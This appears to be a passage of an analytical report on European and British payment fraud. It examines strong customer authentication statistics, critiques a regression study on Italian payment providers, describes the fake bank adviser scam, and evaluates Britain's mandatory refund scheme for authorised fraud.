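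The explanation is sensible, but it applies to cards as well. Let r₁ be the fraud rate on payments that a bank checked, r₀ the rate on payments it did not check, and r₁* the rate that the checked payments would have had without the check. Then

r₀ − r₁ = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₀ − r₁*)

The left side is the recorded gap. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the check, and the second is the difference in risk between the two groups. Suppose a bank checks payments that would otherwise have a fraud rate of 30 basis points and lets others through unchecked with a rate of 5. If the check stops two thirds of the fraud, the checked payments end up at 10 basis points and the unchecked ones at 5, so the check appears to double fraud even though it prevents most of it.

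For cards, the second bracket can be positive or negative. Banks try to exempt safe payments, and French banks do this well enough that exempted domestic payments made through 3-D Secure have about half the fraud rate of authenticated ones. But payments without SCA also include purchases from shops that are outside the EEA or that ignored the rule, and these are much riskier than average.

Fraud can also move from checked payments to unchecked ones, because a thief with a stolen card number will look for a shop that doesn't ask for a second factor. Suppose two equally large groups of payments each suffer 10 frauds, and the bank then starts checking one group. If 5 frauds move to the other group, the counts become 5 and 15. The unchecked group now has three times as many frauds, although the total is still 20. Because this displacement widens the gap without preventing any fraud, the twofold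 difference in the EEA figures is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the benefit of SCA.

### The seventeenfold gap outside Europe

In 2024, card payments to payees outside the EEA had a fraud rate 17 times that of domestic card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that the absence of SCA requirements might be the reason, and they include the gap among the findings that support SCA. The Observatoire breaks down a similar gap by channel for French cards, and the table gives its 2025 fraud rates in basis points.

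| Location of the payee | All card transactions | Remote payments | In-person payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.6 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Elsewhere in the EEA | 16.4 | 22.7 | 1.8 |
| Outside the EEA | 37.6 | 62.2 | 14.1 |

Across all transactions, the fraud rate outside the EEA is 14 times the rate in France. Part of the gap comes from the mix of payments, since remote payments make up 85 per cent of transactions on French cards outside the EEA and only 23 per cent of those in France. For remote payments alone, the ratio is just under 9. For in-person payments it is about 18, but that gap has little to do with two-factor checks online. The Observatoire attributes it to weaker technology abroad, such as terminals that still read the magnetic stripe.

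In the middle row, remote payments to shops elsewhere in the EEA have three times the domestic fraud rate, although those shops fall under the same SCA rule as French shops. Buying across a border therefore raises fraud even under the same rule, perhaps because criminals prefer to defraud victims in another country or because police forces and banks cooperate poorly. A fairer comparison is between foreign shops under the rule, with a fraud rate of 22.7, and foreign shops outside it, with a rate of 62.2. The ratio is 2.7, far below 17, and it still includes the effect of any other difference between an online shop in Spain and one in, say, Brazil.

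### A panel of Italian payment providers

One way to avoid comparing unlike payments is to follow the same bank over time. Cologgi did this using Italian providers' reports for the five half-years from mid-2019 to the end of 2021, when they were moving their customers to SCA. The sample has 554 providers and 2,421 observations, each covering one provider in one half-year. Cologgi estimates that SCA reduced fraud risk by 60 per cent for remote card payments and 80 per cent for e-money.

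The estimates come from this equation, run separately for payments with SCA and payments without:

ln Fraud(i,t) = α + xⱼ · ln Payments(i,t,j) + u(i) + h(t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is the provider, t is the half-year and j is the kind of remote payment, with SCA or without. Fraud is the total value of fraud on the payment method. The term u(i) absorbs whatever is constant about a provider, such as its size or the habits of its customers, and h(t) absorbs whatever affects all providers at once, such as a lockdown. The remainder is ε. Because both sides are in logarithms, xⱼ is an elasticity, so if payments of kind j rise by 1 per cent, fraud rises by xⱼ per cent.

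Cologgi then expresses the difference between the two elasticities as a percentage of the elasticity without SCA. For domestic cards, this is (0.127 − 0.305) / 0.305, or −58 per cent.

| Payments | Elasticity with SCA | Elasticity without SCA | Claimed reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, domestic | 0.127 | 0.305 | 58% |
| Cards, elsewhere in the EEA | 0.125 | 0.322 | 61% |
| Cards, outside the EEA | 0.154 | 0.324 | 52% |
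| E-money, domestic | 0.051 | 0.262 | 81% |
| E-money, elsewhere in the EEA | 0.082 | 0.356 | 77% |
| E-money, outside the EEA | 0.153 | 0.354 | 57% |

All six differences are statistically significant. The trouble is what they measure.

### Why the elasticities do not measure the effect of the check

The calculation in this part is not in Cologgi's paper. Write S for a bank's remote payments with SCA, N for those without, and r_S and r_N for their fraud rates. Total fraud is

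F = r_S · S + r_N · N

If S grows by 1 per cent and N stays the same, F grows by r_S · S / F per cent. The elasticity with respect to S is therefore the share of fraud that occurs on SCA payments, and the elasticity with respect to N is the share that occurs on other payments. A kind of payment that accounts for little of the total fraud will have a low elasticity, however high its fraud rate.

Suppose a bank has €100 million of remote payments, €30 million of them under SCA, and both kinds have a fraud rate of 10 basis points. Total fraud is €100,000. Increasing SCA payments by 1 per cent adds €300,000 of payments and €300 of fraud, which raises total fraud by 0.3 per cent. Increasing the other payments by 1 per cent adds €700,000 of payments and €700 of fraud, which raises total fraud by 0.7 per cent. The elasticities are therefore 0.30 and 0.70, and Cologgi's formula gives a 57 per cent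 reduction in risk, even though SCA has no effect on fraud in this example.

Thirty per cent is close to the real figure. An appendix to the paper puts SCA's share of remote card and e-money spending at 27 per cent over the whole period, which with equal fraud rates would give an apparent reduction of 63 per cent. The formula can also be run backwards, since the two elasticities should stand in the ratio

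x_S / x_N = (r_S / r_N) · (S / N)

For domestic cards the left side is 0.127 / 0.305, or 0.42. With 27 per cent of spending under SCA, the fraud rate is about 13 per cent higher on SCA payments than on other payments. But SCA's share rose from 11 per cent at the start to 47 per cent at the end. With the same elasticities, the fraud rate on SCA payments would be more than three times the rate on other payments at an 11 per cent share, and less than half of it at 47 per cent. The estimates are therefore compatible with a large benefit from SCA, no benefit, or harm.

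The real regressions are messier than this because each one leaves out the other kind of payment. When a bank moves existing customers to SCA, S rises as N falls. If fraud rates are equal, total fraud doesn't change, which pushes both elasticities towards zero. When a bank's whole online business grows, S and N rise together, and each elasticity includes fraud from the other kind. The estimated coefficients mix these cases in unknown proportions. Including both kinds in one regression would solve this, but the elasticities would still reflect shares.

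The estimates have two smaller weaknesses. The significance test treats the two coefficients as if they came from unrelated samples, although both come from the same providers and the same fraud totals. Also, all the regressions, for cards and for e-money, are reported with the same 2,421 observations, even though some providers must have had half-years with no fraud or no SCA payments, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The paper does not explain how these zeros were handled, and the choice can matter a lot for a variable that starts near zero.

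A better regression using the same reports would relate each bank's fraud rate, rather than its total fraud, to the share of its remote spending under SCA, with the same terms for provider and half-year. The size of the two kinds of payment would then no longer drive the result, although banks that adopted SCA early might still have differed from late ones in other ways.

### Which Italian results survive

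The paper's finding that exempted payments are no riskier than SCA payments relies on the same comparison of elasticities and fails for the same reason. Exempted payments were a small part of remote spending, so their elasticity was small too. The e-money result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's raw figures, which put the fraud rate on domestic remote e-money payments at 5.6 basis points with SCA and 5.3 without. Cologgi attributes the contrast with the 81 per cent estimate to differences between providers, but the arithmetic above is a simpler explanation.

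The descriptive figures do not depend on the regression and stand. They cover remote payments by card and e-money together.

| | Late 2019 | Early 2020 | Late 2020 | Early 2021 | Late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value under SCA | 11% | 11% | 20% | 39% | 47% |
| Fraud rate, basis points | 17.9 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The fraud rate fell by two fifths as SCA spread, but the timing suggests that SCA may not explain the whole fall. Between early and late 2020 the rate fell by 21 per cent, although only about a tenth of remote spending moved under SCA. Even a perfect check could not have caused that drop unless the payments that moved first were much riskier than average. Either banks started with their riskiest payments or something else lowered the fraud rate in the same months. The pandemic is an obvious candidate, because it sent many ordinary purchases online. In the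 last half-year the SCA share rose by another 8 percentage points and the fraud rate did not change.

Cologgi also estimates what SCA saved by comparing actual fraud with what it would have been if the rate had stayed at its 2019 level. Over the five half-years, fraud would have totalled €264 million at that rate, against an actual €201 million, a saving of about €25 million a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the saving includes the effects of everything that changed after 2019, not only SCA.

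### French online card fraud, 2020 to 2025

The French series is longer and covers the country with the highest card fraud rate in the EEA. It also includes every online payment made with a French card, checked or not. The overall fraud rate therefore avoids the problem of comparing unlike groups, since a bank can't change that rate just by sorting safe and risky payments into separate groups.

The fraud rate on online card payments halved between 2020 and 2025, from €249 per €100,000 spent to €124. The table gives the rates in basis points. The last three columns are calculated from totals in the tables of the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, which lack the figures needed for the 2020 split.

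| | Online card spending | Online card fraud | Fraud rate | Share of spending under SCA | Fraud rate with SCA | Fraud rate without SCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €147 billion | €365 million | 24.9 | | | |
| 2021 | €177 billion | €347 million | 19.6 | 48% | 12.1 | 26.5 |
| 2022 | €191 billion | €316 million | 16.5 | 59% | 11.0 | 24.3 |
| 2023 | €220 billion | €351 million | 16.0 | 64% | 10.1 | 26.4 |
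| 2024 | €242 billion | €375 million | 15.5 | 64% | 9.1 | 26.6 |
| 2025 | €268 billion | €332 million | 12.4 | 63% | 8.3 | 19.3 |

SCA became a legal requirement in September 2019. King put the French card-not-present fraud rate at 26.0 basis points in 2017. Adding phone and postal orders to the online figures for 2020 gives 25.4, so if the two figures cover the same payments, the rate hardly changed in the first fifteen months of the requirement. It dropped after the grace period ended on 31 December 2020. Two thirds of the fall since 2020 came in 2021 and 2022, and the rate then levelled off for two years as SCA's share of spending settled at just under two thirds.

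The best evidence in the French data that SCA itself prevents fraud comes from changes between 2021 and 2023. The fraud rate on payments without SCA hardly changed, while the rate on payments with it fell by 2 basis points. About two thirds of the fall in the overall rate came from spending that moved from payments without SCA to payments with it. If SCA had no effect and the payments that moved were simply safer, the fraud rate on the remaining payments without SCA should have risen and the overall rate should have stayed the same.

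It is still a before-and-after comparison. PSD2's technical standards also made banks monitor payments for signs of fraud, so better risk analysis came in with the second factor. Online spending grew by 83 per cent in five years, and, as with chip cards, growth in low-risk purchases may account for part of the fall.

Payments to foreign shops provide a rough control group. The same French banks issue the cards and the same criminals hold the stolen numbers, but SCA binds only the shops inside the EEA. From 2020 to 2022, the fraud rate on French cards fell by about half at shops elsewhere in the EEA, from 42.9 basis points to 21.2, and by about a sixth at shops outside it, from 53.3 to 44.1. The difference is in the direction the rule's supporters would predict. Fraud outside the EEA also did not rise as a share of spending, which it should have done if thieves had simply taken their stolen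 numbers to shops there.

This comparison also has weaknesses. The figures combine online and in-person payments, and the mix of the two changed when foreign travel collapsed in 2020. Britain, which has many online shops, also left the EU's single market at the end of 2020 and now counts as outside the EEA. A halving in one group against a fall of a sixth in the other is a large difference for these changes to explain, but it is not a precise estimate.

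### Why the French rate fell again in 2025

The second drop had a different cause. SCA covered about the same share of online spending in 2025 as in 2024, and fraud on payments that passed it stayed at €140 million, while fraud on payments without SCA fell by €44 million. The table shows fraud on online card payments in 2025.

| Kind of online card payment | Share of spending | Share of fraud | Fraud rate, basis points |
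|---|---|---|---|
| With SCA | 63% | 42% | 8.3 |
| Lawfully exempt | 19% | 8% | 5.6 |
| Charged by the shop under a standing agreement | 14% | 25% | 22.2 |
| Shop's bank outside the EU, no 3-D Secure or SCA | 1% | 10% | 143.5 |
| Neither 3-D Secure nor SCA, in breach of PSD2 | 3% | 14% | 53.1 |

The third row covers arrangements such as subscriptions and deferred payments, where the customer should pass SCA once, when agreeing to the arrangement, and the shop then charges the card without asking again. Some of the fraud that banks record in this row may actually be subscription disputes. A customer who has forgotten signing up, or denies it, challenges the charge, and the bank often refunds it as fraud.

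The last row is the most informative about enforcement. More than five years after SCA became law, French cardholders still made €8.9 billion in online payments that broke the rule in one year, and those payments had more than six times the fraud rate of authenticated ones. Part of that difference arises because thieves seek out shops that accept such payments, so extending SCA to all of these shops would probably prevent less fraud than the ratio implies.

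In June 2024 the Observatoire adopted a plan that told French banks to refuse online payments outside 3-D Secure once a card's spending at one shop within 24 hours exceeded a set limit. Charges under standing agreements are exempt. Banks lowered the limit in steps until it reached one cent in January 2026 for shops whose banks are in the EEA. The Observatoire credits the plan and related work with the fall in fraud in 2025. It also asked a few shops with high fraud on standing agreements to draw up their own plans, and fraud on those agreements fell by €23 million, about half of the total improvement on payments without SCA. General measures for these payments had barely begun, so the fall may reflect action by a few large shops, or fewer disputes.

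Payments by phone and post, which SCA does not cover, show how the fraud rate can be a misleading guide to such measures. Since June 2024 most of them have had a limit of €500 a day per card and shop. In 2025 spending on these payments fell by 21 per cent and fraud by 7 per cent. Because legitimate spending fell faster than fraud, the fraud rate rose from 27.1 to 32.2 basis points even though losses fell.

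### Did French fraud move to bank transfers?

Total payment fraud in France was €1.242 billion in 2021 and €1.241 billion in 2025. In *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*, the slides for the report's press launch, Beau and Lasalle (2026) describe fraud rates as under control but fraud as shifting. In 2025, fraud on remote card payments fell by €46 million and fraud on credit transfers rose by €130 million, most of it through online banking.

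The displacement formula from the chip card comparison gives a D of about 1.4 for 2025. At its 2024 rate, online card fraud would have reached about €415 million, some €83 million more than it did. Transfer fraud would have reached €370 million at its 2024 rate, but it reached €485 million, an excess of €115 million. Displacement alone cannot push D above 1 unless criminals who switch also steal more than they did before. That is possible, because the average fraudulent transfer in France was about €1,670 in 2025 and the average fraudulent card payment €66. But transfer fraud that grew for other reasons would produce the same figure. Instant transfers more than doubled in value in 2025, which gave criminals more payments to attack and left less time to stop them.

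Card fraud relies mostly on stolen details, while transfer fraud relies mostly on deceiving the account holder. Payment statistics cannot show whether the same gangs commit both, so answering that would require police files.

France may soon have better evidence on displacement between countries. In 2026 it extended the limits on payments outside 3-D Secure to foreign shops, region by region: €1.01 for Britain, Switzerland and other European countries outside the EEA from March, €100 for Africa and the Middle East from July, and €500 for Asia, the Americas and most of the Pacific from September. If the limits work, fraud on French cards should fall in each region soon after its limit takes effect, and not before. If criminals merely move, fraud should rise for a while in the regions where the limits have not yet started. The regions are not alike, because the Observatoire chose the order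 by how familiar each one is with 3-D Secure. But the staggered dates let researchers compare shops already subject to the limits with shops that are not yet, which the single European deadline did not allow.

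## Fraud on correctly authenticated payments: loss records and reimbursement data

Strong customer authentication stops a thief who has only a card number, but it does little against one who can persuade the account holder to complete the check. This second kind of fraud has grown, while the fraud rate on online card payments has fallen.

### How a fake bank adviser gets a customer through the checks

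In France, this fraud most often involves a fake bank adviser, according to the Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). The following case is invented but uses the method that the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement describes.

A man in Lille gets a text message about an undelivered parcel. He follows the link and enters his name, phone number and card details on a fake page. A few days later a woman calls, claiming to be from his bank's fraud department. She is believable because she knows his name and card number, and his screen may even show the bank's number if the phone operators have not authenticated the call. She tells him that someone is trying to spend €1,900 on his card.

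While they talk, her accomplice types the card details into the checkout of a real online shop. The shop sends a 3-D Secure request, and the bank finds the payment unusual and asks the customer to authenticate. The caller has already told him that a notification will appear for €1,900 and that approving it will cancel the payment. The notification shows that amount, which seems to confirm her story. He touches the fingerprint sensor, his phone computes a valid code, and the bank accepts it.

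If the criminals also have his online banking password, they can go further. The Observatoire advises banks to watch for customers who close a savings account, add a new payee and raise the transfer limit before making an unusually large transfer. A caller can talk a customer through each step. In other versions the customer makes the transfer himself, to a "safe account" that the criminal controls, or reads out a one-time code that the criminal uses to register the card in a phone wallet. Some gangs send a courier to collect the card. The Observatoire attributes a rise in the French fraud rate on cash withdrawals in 2025 to fake couriers.

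Requiring two independent factors does not help the man in Lille because he supplies both himself. The requirement protects against a thief who has stolen one factor, but here only the card details were stolen. Dynamic linking doesn't help either, because it makes the code useless only if someone changes the amount or payee after approval, and the criminal chose both before he saw them.

The remaining safeguard is the customer's reading of the screen, and the caller has told him how to read it. In 2023 the Observatoire recommended that banks show the amount, the payee and a warning that approval is irrevocable, with a clear option to refuse. This information contradicts what the caller has said, so it should protect some people, but the caller is still on the line to answer questions. The Banque de France's simpler advice is that a bank never needs its customer to do anything to stop a suspicious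 payment.

### What authentication leaves unproven

Authentication proves who approved a payment and, with dynamic linking, which amount and payee they approved, but not that they understood the payment or made it freely.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, divides authorised fraud into two types according to what the payer misunderstands. In "malicious redirection", she means to pay somebody legitimate, such as her solicitor, but a criminal gets her to send the money to another account. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money goes where she intended, but the investment fund is fictitious or the goods never arrive. A better identity check might expose a redirection, but it is much less useful against a malicious payee, who may be using a real name and a real account.

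Customers can also be pressured into making correctly authenticated payments. In April 2025, two customers of a British bank, whom the police identified as vulnerable, went to their branch because a roofing company wanted another £15,000. They had already paid it £16,000 by chip and PIN for gutter work. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. An employee called the police, who arrested both men. The chip and PIN had been genuine, and the bank noticed the problem only because an employee spoke to the customers.

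Some French banking apps now try to automate part of this judgement by checking whether the customer is on a phone call while approving a payment. The check gives evidence about the customer's circumstances rather than their identity, and it will often wrongly suggest fraud, because many people pay bills while talking to a relative. The evidence can still matter in a dispute because, as the EBA and ECB acknowledge, a bank cannot automatically assume that an authenticated payment was authorised.

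### What the loss records show

In the European Economic Area, manipulation of the payer made up 65 per cent of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024. By number of transfers, its share rose from 55 to 71 per cent. Applying the value shares to each year's total gives about €1.3 billion of manipulation fraud in 2023 and €1.85 billion in 2024. Other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion, so manipulation accounts for the whole increase in the value of credit-transfer fraud.

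In 2024 payment service users bore around 85 per cent of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, compared with 38 per cent for card fraud. The EBA and ECB think differences in liability law may be one reason for the gap. Most transfer fraud now involves customers who ordered the payment themselves and so have no right to an immediate refund under PSD2.

French deception fraud rose by 34 per cent in 2025, to €516 million, and made up 41.6 per cent of all payment fraud. This figure is a proxy, which the Observatoire calculates by adding all fraud on card payments that passed SCA to all fraud on transfers made through online banking. It includes some cases without persuasion at the time of payment, such as when a thief logs in with a stolen password. It also leaves out a great deal, because the Observatoire does not treat investment scams, romance scams or fake online sales as payment fraud.

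British statistics include those scams, so the two countries' totals are not comparable. In Britain, authorised fraud rose 19 per cent to £576.4 million in 2025, while unauthorised fraud fell 5 per cent to £703.4 million. The table gives UK Finance's figures in millions of pounds.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of bank or police | 137.3 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Other impersonation | 77.5 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
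| Invoice and mandate scams | 56.7 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Impersonation of a chief executive | 12.7 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Purchase scams | 64.1 | 98.7 | 118.1 |
| Investment scams | 171.7 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
| Romance scams | 30.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Advance fee scams | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.4 |
| All authorised fraud | 583.2 | 484.0 | 576.4 |
| All unauthorised fraud | 730.4 | 744.2 | 703.4 |

The first four rows are redirection scams, and losses to them halved between 2021 and 2025. The next four are malicious payee scams, where losses rose by nearly half. Chief executive fraud, where one might expect voice cloning to appear early, fell to 197 cases. In France, by contrast, police reports of fake transfer orders against organisations fell slightly in 2025, from 680 to 640, but losses rose from €36 million to €43 million. The French interior ministry thinks AI-generated emails, voices and images could help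 to sustain this fraud. Neither country counts how many of these cases involved AI.

In Britain, UK Finance also counts some deception as unauthorised card fraud, such as when a criminal talks a customer into revealing a one-time code and then uses it. Such cases help explain why remote card fraud reached a record 3.2 million cases in 2025, although the average loss fell from £300 in 2016 to £132. Some of the fall in bank impersonation may therefore reflect callers now asking for a code instead of a transfer.

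### French card fraud and deception fraud, 2018 to 2025

The Observatoire attributes the growth of deception to the stronger technical security that came with SCA. The French data allow a rough test of this claim of displacement, although the deception series begins only in 2021. The amounts are in millions of euros.

| | All card fraud | Fraud on card payments with SCA | Fraud on online banking transfers | Deception fraud (sum of the last two) |
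|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 439 | | | |
| 2019 | 470 | | | |
| 2020 | 473 | | | |
| 2021 | 464 | 103 | 166 | 269 |
| 2022 | 464 | 124 | 216 | 340 |
| 2023 | 496 | 142 | 237 | 379 |
| 2024 | 519 | 140 | 244 | 384 |
| 2025 | 475 | 140 | 376 | 516 |

Card fraud was €36 million higher in 2025 than in 2018, but its rate fell from about 6.2 basis points to 4.7 as card spending grew from €704 billion to just over €1,000 billion. Deception fraud rose by €247 million from 2021 to 2025. Part of that increase is double counting, because fraud on card payments with SCA appears in both the card fraud and deception fraud totals. Excluding those payments, card fraud fell by €26 million over the same period.

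The comparison is more favourable to the displacement theory if card fraud is measured against what it would have been at the 2021 rate. At that rate, it would have reached about €595 million in 2025, €120 million more than it did. Fraud on online banking transfers rose by €210 million, which gives a D of about 1.8, higher than the 1.4 calculated earlier for 2025 alone. If each euro saved on cards had become a euro of transfer fraud, displacement would explain a little over half of the rise in transfer fraud.

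The yearly changes fit displacement no better. Deception fraud rose by €71 million in 2022, soon after banks began to enforce SCA, when displacement would be expected. But in 2023 card fraud and deception fraud rose together, and in 2024 deception fraud hardly grew. Its largest rise came in 2025, four years after the grace period ended. Total French fraud was the same in 2021 and 2025, but this does not show that a fixed amount of crime moved from cards to deception, because cards contributed little to that balance. Fraud outside cards and online banking, chiefly on cheques and on transfers made by other routes, fell by about €220 million.

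Britain, which has the same SCA requirement, gives another reason for doubt. Its regulator ended the grace period in March 2022, and authorised fraud fell by 17 per cent that year. Losses to bank and police impersonation have fallen every year since, to 40 per cent of their 2021 level. If SCA inevitably drove criminals to impersonate banks, British losses should have risen as French losses did. Some displacement in France still seems likely, because the fake adviser's method fits the check so precisely, but displacement probably accounts for a minority of the growth in deception fraud across Europe.

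### Instant transfers, social media and scam centres

The growth of instant transfers, to about €506 billion in 2025, is a plausible alternative explanation for the rise in transfer fraud in France. Fraud on instant transfers rose by €98 million that year, three quarters of the total rise in transfer fraud. The fraud rate on them fell from 4.65 basis points to 4.08, though it is still about 20 times the rate on ordinary euro transfers, which include large business payments. The falling rate is consistent with consumers moving everyday payments to the instant system and fraud moving with them. The speed of the transfers may still matter. In Britain, however, about 80 per cent of authorised fraud losses went through Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system, in both 2020 and 2025, so faster transfers cannot explain the British rise in 2025.

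Social media is more plausibly responsible for the scams that are growing. UK Finance traces 66 per cent of authorised fraud cases to online sources and 17 per cent to phone networks, but the two account for similar shares of losses because phone cases are larger. The online share of cases was 78 per cent in 2022, but the trend is less clear than the current split because the share of losses with no known origin has since risen from 4 to 24 per cent. The figures rely on victims' accounts of where the fraud began, which UK Finance does not check case by case.

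Organised scam centres are the hardest cause to measure. Payment records do not identify the gang behind a loss, so the centres' share is unknown. Two anti-fraud companies, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminal networks run compounds staffed by trafficking victims. Both companies sell the defences they recommend, but UK Finance also describes investment scams as a worldwide problem, from Canada to Malaysia. The United States has no SCA requirement, yet investment fraud caused larger losses than any other crime in the FBI's figures for 2025. This is evidence against SCA being the main cause of investment scams anywhere.

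### Checking the payee's name

Since 9 October 2025, most banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. Britain's largest banking groups introduced a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. The payer enters both details, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether they match, and the payer sees the answer before approving the payment.

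European transfers used to go to whatever account number the payer entered, even if the name didn't match. The name check addresses this weakness and is particularly suited to invoice fraud, in which a criminal sends a genuine supplier's bill with a different account number. British losses to invoice and mandate scams fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and the number of cases halved. The check may have contributed, but other redirection scams also fell, and banks added warnings and improved their monitoring in the same years. Nobody has isolated the effect of the name check.

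The payee-name check is weaker against a fake adviser, who can say that the "safe account" is in a colleague's name or that the mismatch proves the customer's account is under attack. It does nothing against someone who sells a worthless investment and uses an account in the advertised name. It also does not cover every payment, since transfers outside the euro system may have no check. The rise in French transfer fraud in 2025 is little evidence of how well the check works, because it was in force for only the last 12 weeks of the year.

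### Mandatory reimbursement in Britain

On 7 October 2024 Britain began to require banks and other payment firms to refund victims of authorised fraud. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and the firm that received the money then bears half the cost. The duty covers consumers, very small businesses and charities who paid by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100. Victims must claim within 13 months of the payment. The scheme generally excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts and ordinary disputes with a seller.

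A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was careless, unless they were vulnerable in a way that mattered to the scam. Like the liability shift for chip cards, the rule gives firms a financial reason to prevent fraud. It also applies to receiving firms, which previously lost almost nothing when a criminal used one of their accounts.

*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, found that authorised fraud over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower in the first year than in 2023, a difference of £73 million a year. Frontier Economics collected monthly data from payment firms and assigned each scam to the date of the payment. Because victims report late, it counted only scams reported within six months, both before and after the change, and it adjusted for the summer peak in fraud.

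Differences in timing explain only part of the gap between UK Finance's 19 per cent rise and the fall that Frontier Economics measured. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, and one claims company found that victims of investment fraud took 18 months on average to report it, so many of the investment cases closed in 2025 began before the scheme. Without investment scams, however, UK Finance's total was £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025, so it did not fall. Losses on international payments, which the scheme does not cover, rose from £26 million to £70 million over the same period. The fall that Frontier Economics measured seems to be real, but it applies to domestic consumer payments and to scams that come to light quickly. It is too early to judge the scheme's effect on long investment scams, now the largest category.

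The change reached every firm at once, so there is no comparison group, and Frontier Economics relies on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. Firms that had not refunded customers before were also more likely to report major new controls. One would expect this pattern from a financial incentive, but firms with unusually high fraud in one period would tend to improve in the next anyway, and some of the worst had the most basic controls to add.

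The measured benefit was a £73 million annual reduction in fraud, and firms' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million. If the scheme caused the whole rise in international scams, and late-reported scams fell in line with the others, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics expects a net gain because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme. The safer reading seems to be that the scheme broke even in its first year, not counting the distress that victims avoided.

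### Why two British refund rates are in circulation

The UK Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims recovered 88 per cent of the money they lost, or £316 million, up to March 2026, while UK Finance puts the share at 61 per cent. Both figures are correct, and they differ mainly because they count different losses. The regulator's figure excludes claims that banks rejected as outside the rules, and nearly a third of the 438,300 claims were not reimbursable.

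| Refund rate by value | Source | Losses counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | UK Payment Systems Regulator | Reimbursable claims over Faster Payments | October 2024 to March 2026 |
| 65% | Frontier Economics | Consumer scams over Faster Payments, including most that the scheme excludes | January to September 2025 |
| 64% | UK Finance | All scams on personal accounts | 2025 |
| 61% | UK Finance | All scams, including those on business accounts | 2025 |
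| 61% | UK Finance | All scams on personal accounts | 2024 |
| 54% | Frontier Economics | Consumer scams over Faster Payments | April 2023 to September 2024 |

The two entries of 61 per cent are a coincidence. The regulator compares its 88 per cent with the 61 per cent for personal accounts in 2024, but warns that the scope differs. A reader who misses the warning will think the scheme raised the refund rate by 27 percentage points. Like for like, the rate rose from 54 to 65 per cent.

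The other British figure for the period before the scheme is similar. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) gives a rate of 60 per cent by value for scams before 7 October 2024 in cases that banks closed that year.

Victims recovered roughly a third of the losses that the 88 per cent leaves out. From April 2025 to March 2026 firms refunded £249.6 million under the scheme, which at 88 per cent implies about £284 million of reimbursable losses. UK Finance's members recorded £501 million of losses on personal accounts in 2025 and returned £320 million. Subtracting the scheme's figures leaves about £217 million of losses outside it, of which victims recovered about £70 million. The periods differ by three months and UK Finance covers a different set of firms, so this is only an indication, but it suggests that whether a payment counts as reimbursable matters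 more to a victim than how generous the scheme is to those it covers.

How much victims recover also depends on their bank. After the scheme began, individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of their customers' confirmed losses. Part of this variation reflects differences in how firms record data and in how many of their customers send money to cryptocurrency exchanges. But one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution while others rejected none, a gap that is hard to explain by differences between their customers.

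### Does a refund make customers careless?

Reimbursement can create what economists call moral hazard. If a payer loses L with probability p and gets back a share r, the expected loss that care would avoid is pL(1 − r). Raising r from 54 to 65 per cent cuts that loss by about a quarter, so a customer who weighs it would take less care, and a dishonest one might invent a scam.

Most of the British evidence suggests the opposite, though some of it is weaker than it sounds. The UK Payment Systems Regulator notes that banks rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care. That figure measures how often banks use the exception for careless customers, and firms told Frontier Economics that it is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Claims rejected as invented came to 0.5 per cent by value, but some firms suspect that more were invented and cannot prove it.

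In a joint response, the FCA and UK Payment Systems Regulator counted 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15 per cent fewer than a year earlier. That count may leave out payments made before the scheme began, as the regulator's published data do, which would make it low at first even if scams had not fallen. Frontier Economics avoids this problem by counting scam payments by date. These fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams such as fake sales. Refunds for purchase scams also rose, from 62 per cent of losses in 2024 to 78 per cent in 2025. This pattern would appear if shoppers had become more careless, or if criminals had turned to smaller sums because banks were stopping large ones.

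The best evidence against the objection that refunds make customers careless comes from before the scheme. In 2023, firms that had signed a voluntary refund code returned 68 per cent of their customers' losses, while firms outside it returned 17 per cent. Average losses on payments covered by the code were almost four times lower than on other payments, when they should have been higher if the objection were right. The signatories were mostly large banks with mature fraud controls, so this does not show that refunds make people careful, but any effect of carelessness must have been small compared with the effect of the banks' own defences.

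Low awareness may also explain any lack of change in customers' behaviour, as only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the policy existed. The objection that refunds make customers careless will therefore face a fairer test as awareness grows. Even then, a refund does not undo all the harm, as 85 per cent of victims report long-term effects.

British banks also object that the rule puts the cost on the wrong industry. UK Finance points out that banks are the only sector that must refund victims, although most cases begin on online platforms. Its members would gain from sharing the cost, but a platform that loses nothing when a fraudulent advertisement succeeds does have little financial reason to check the advertiser. The UK Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

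### Liability for bank impersonation in the EU

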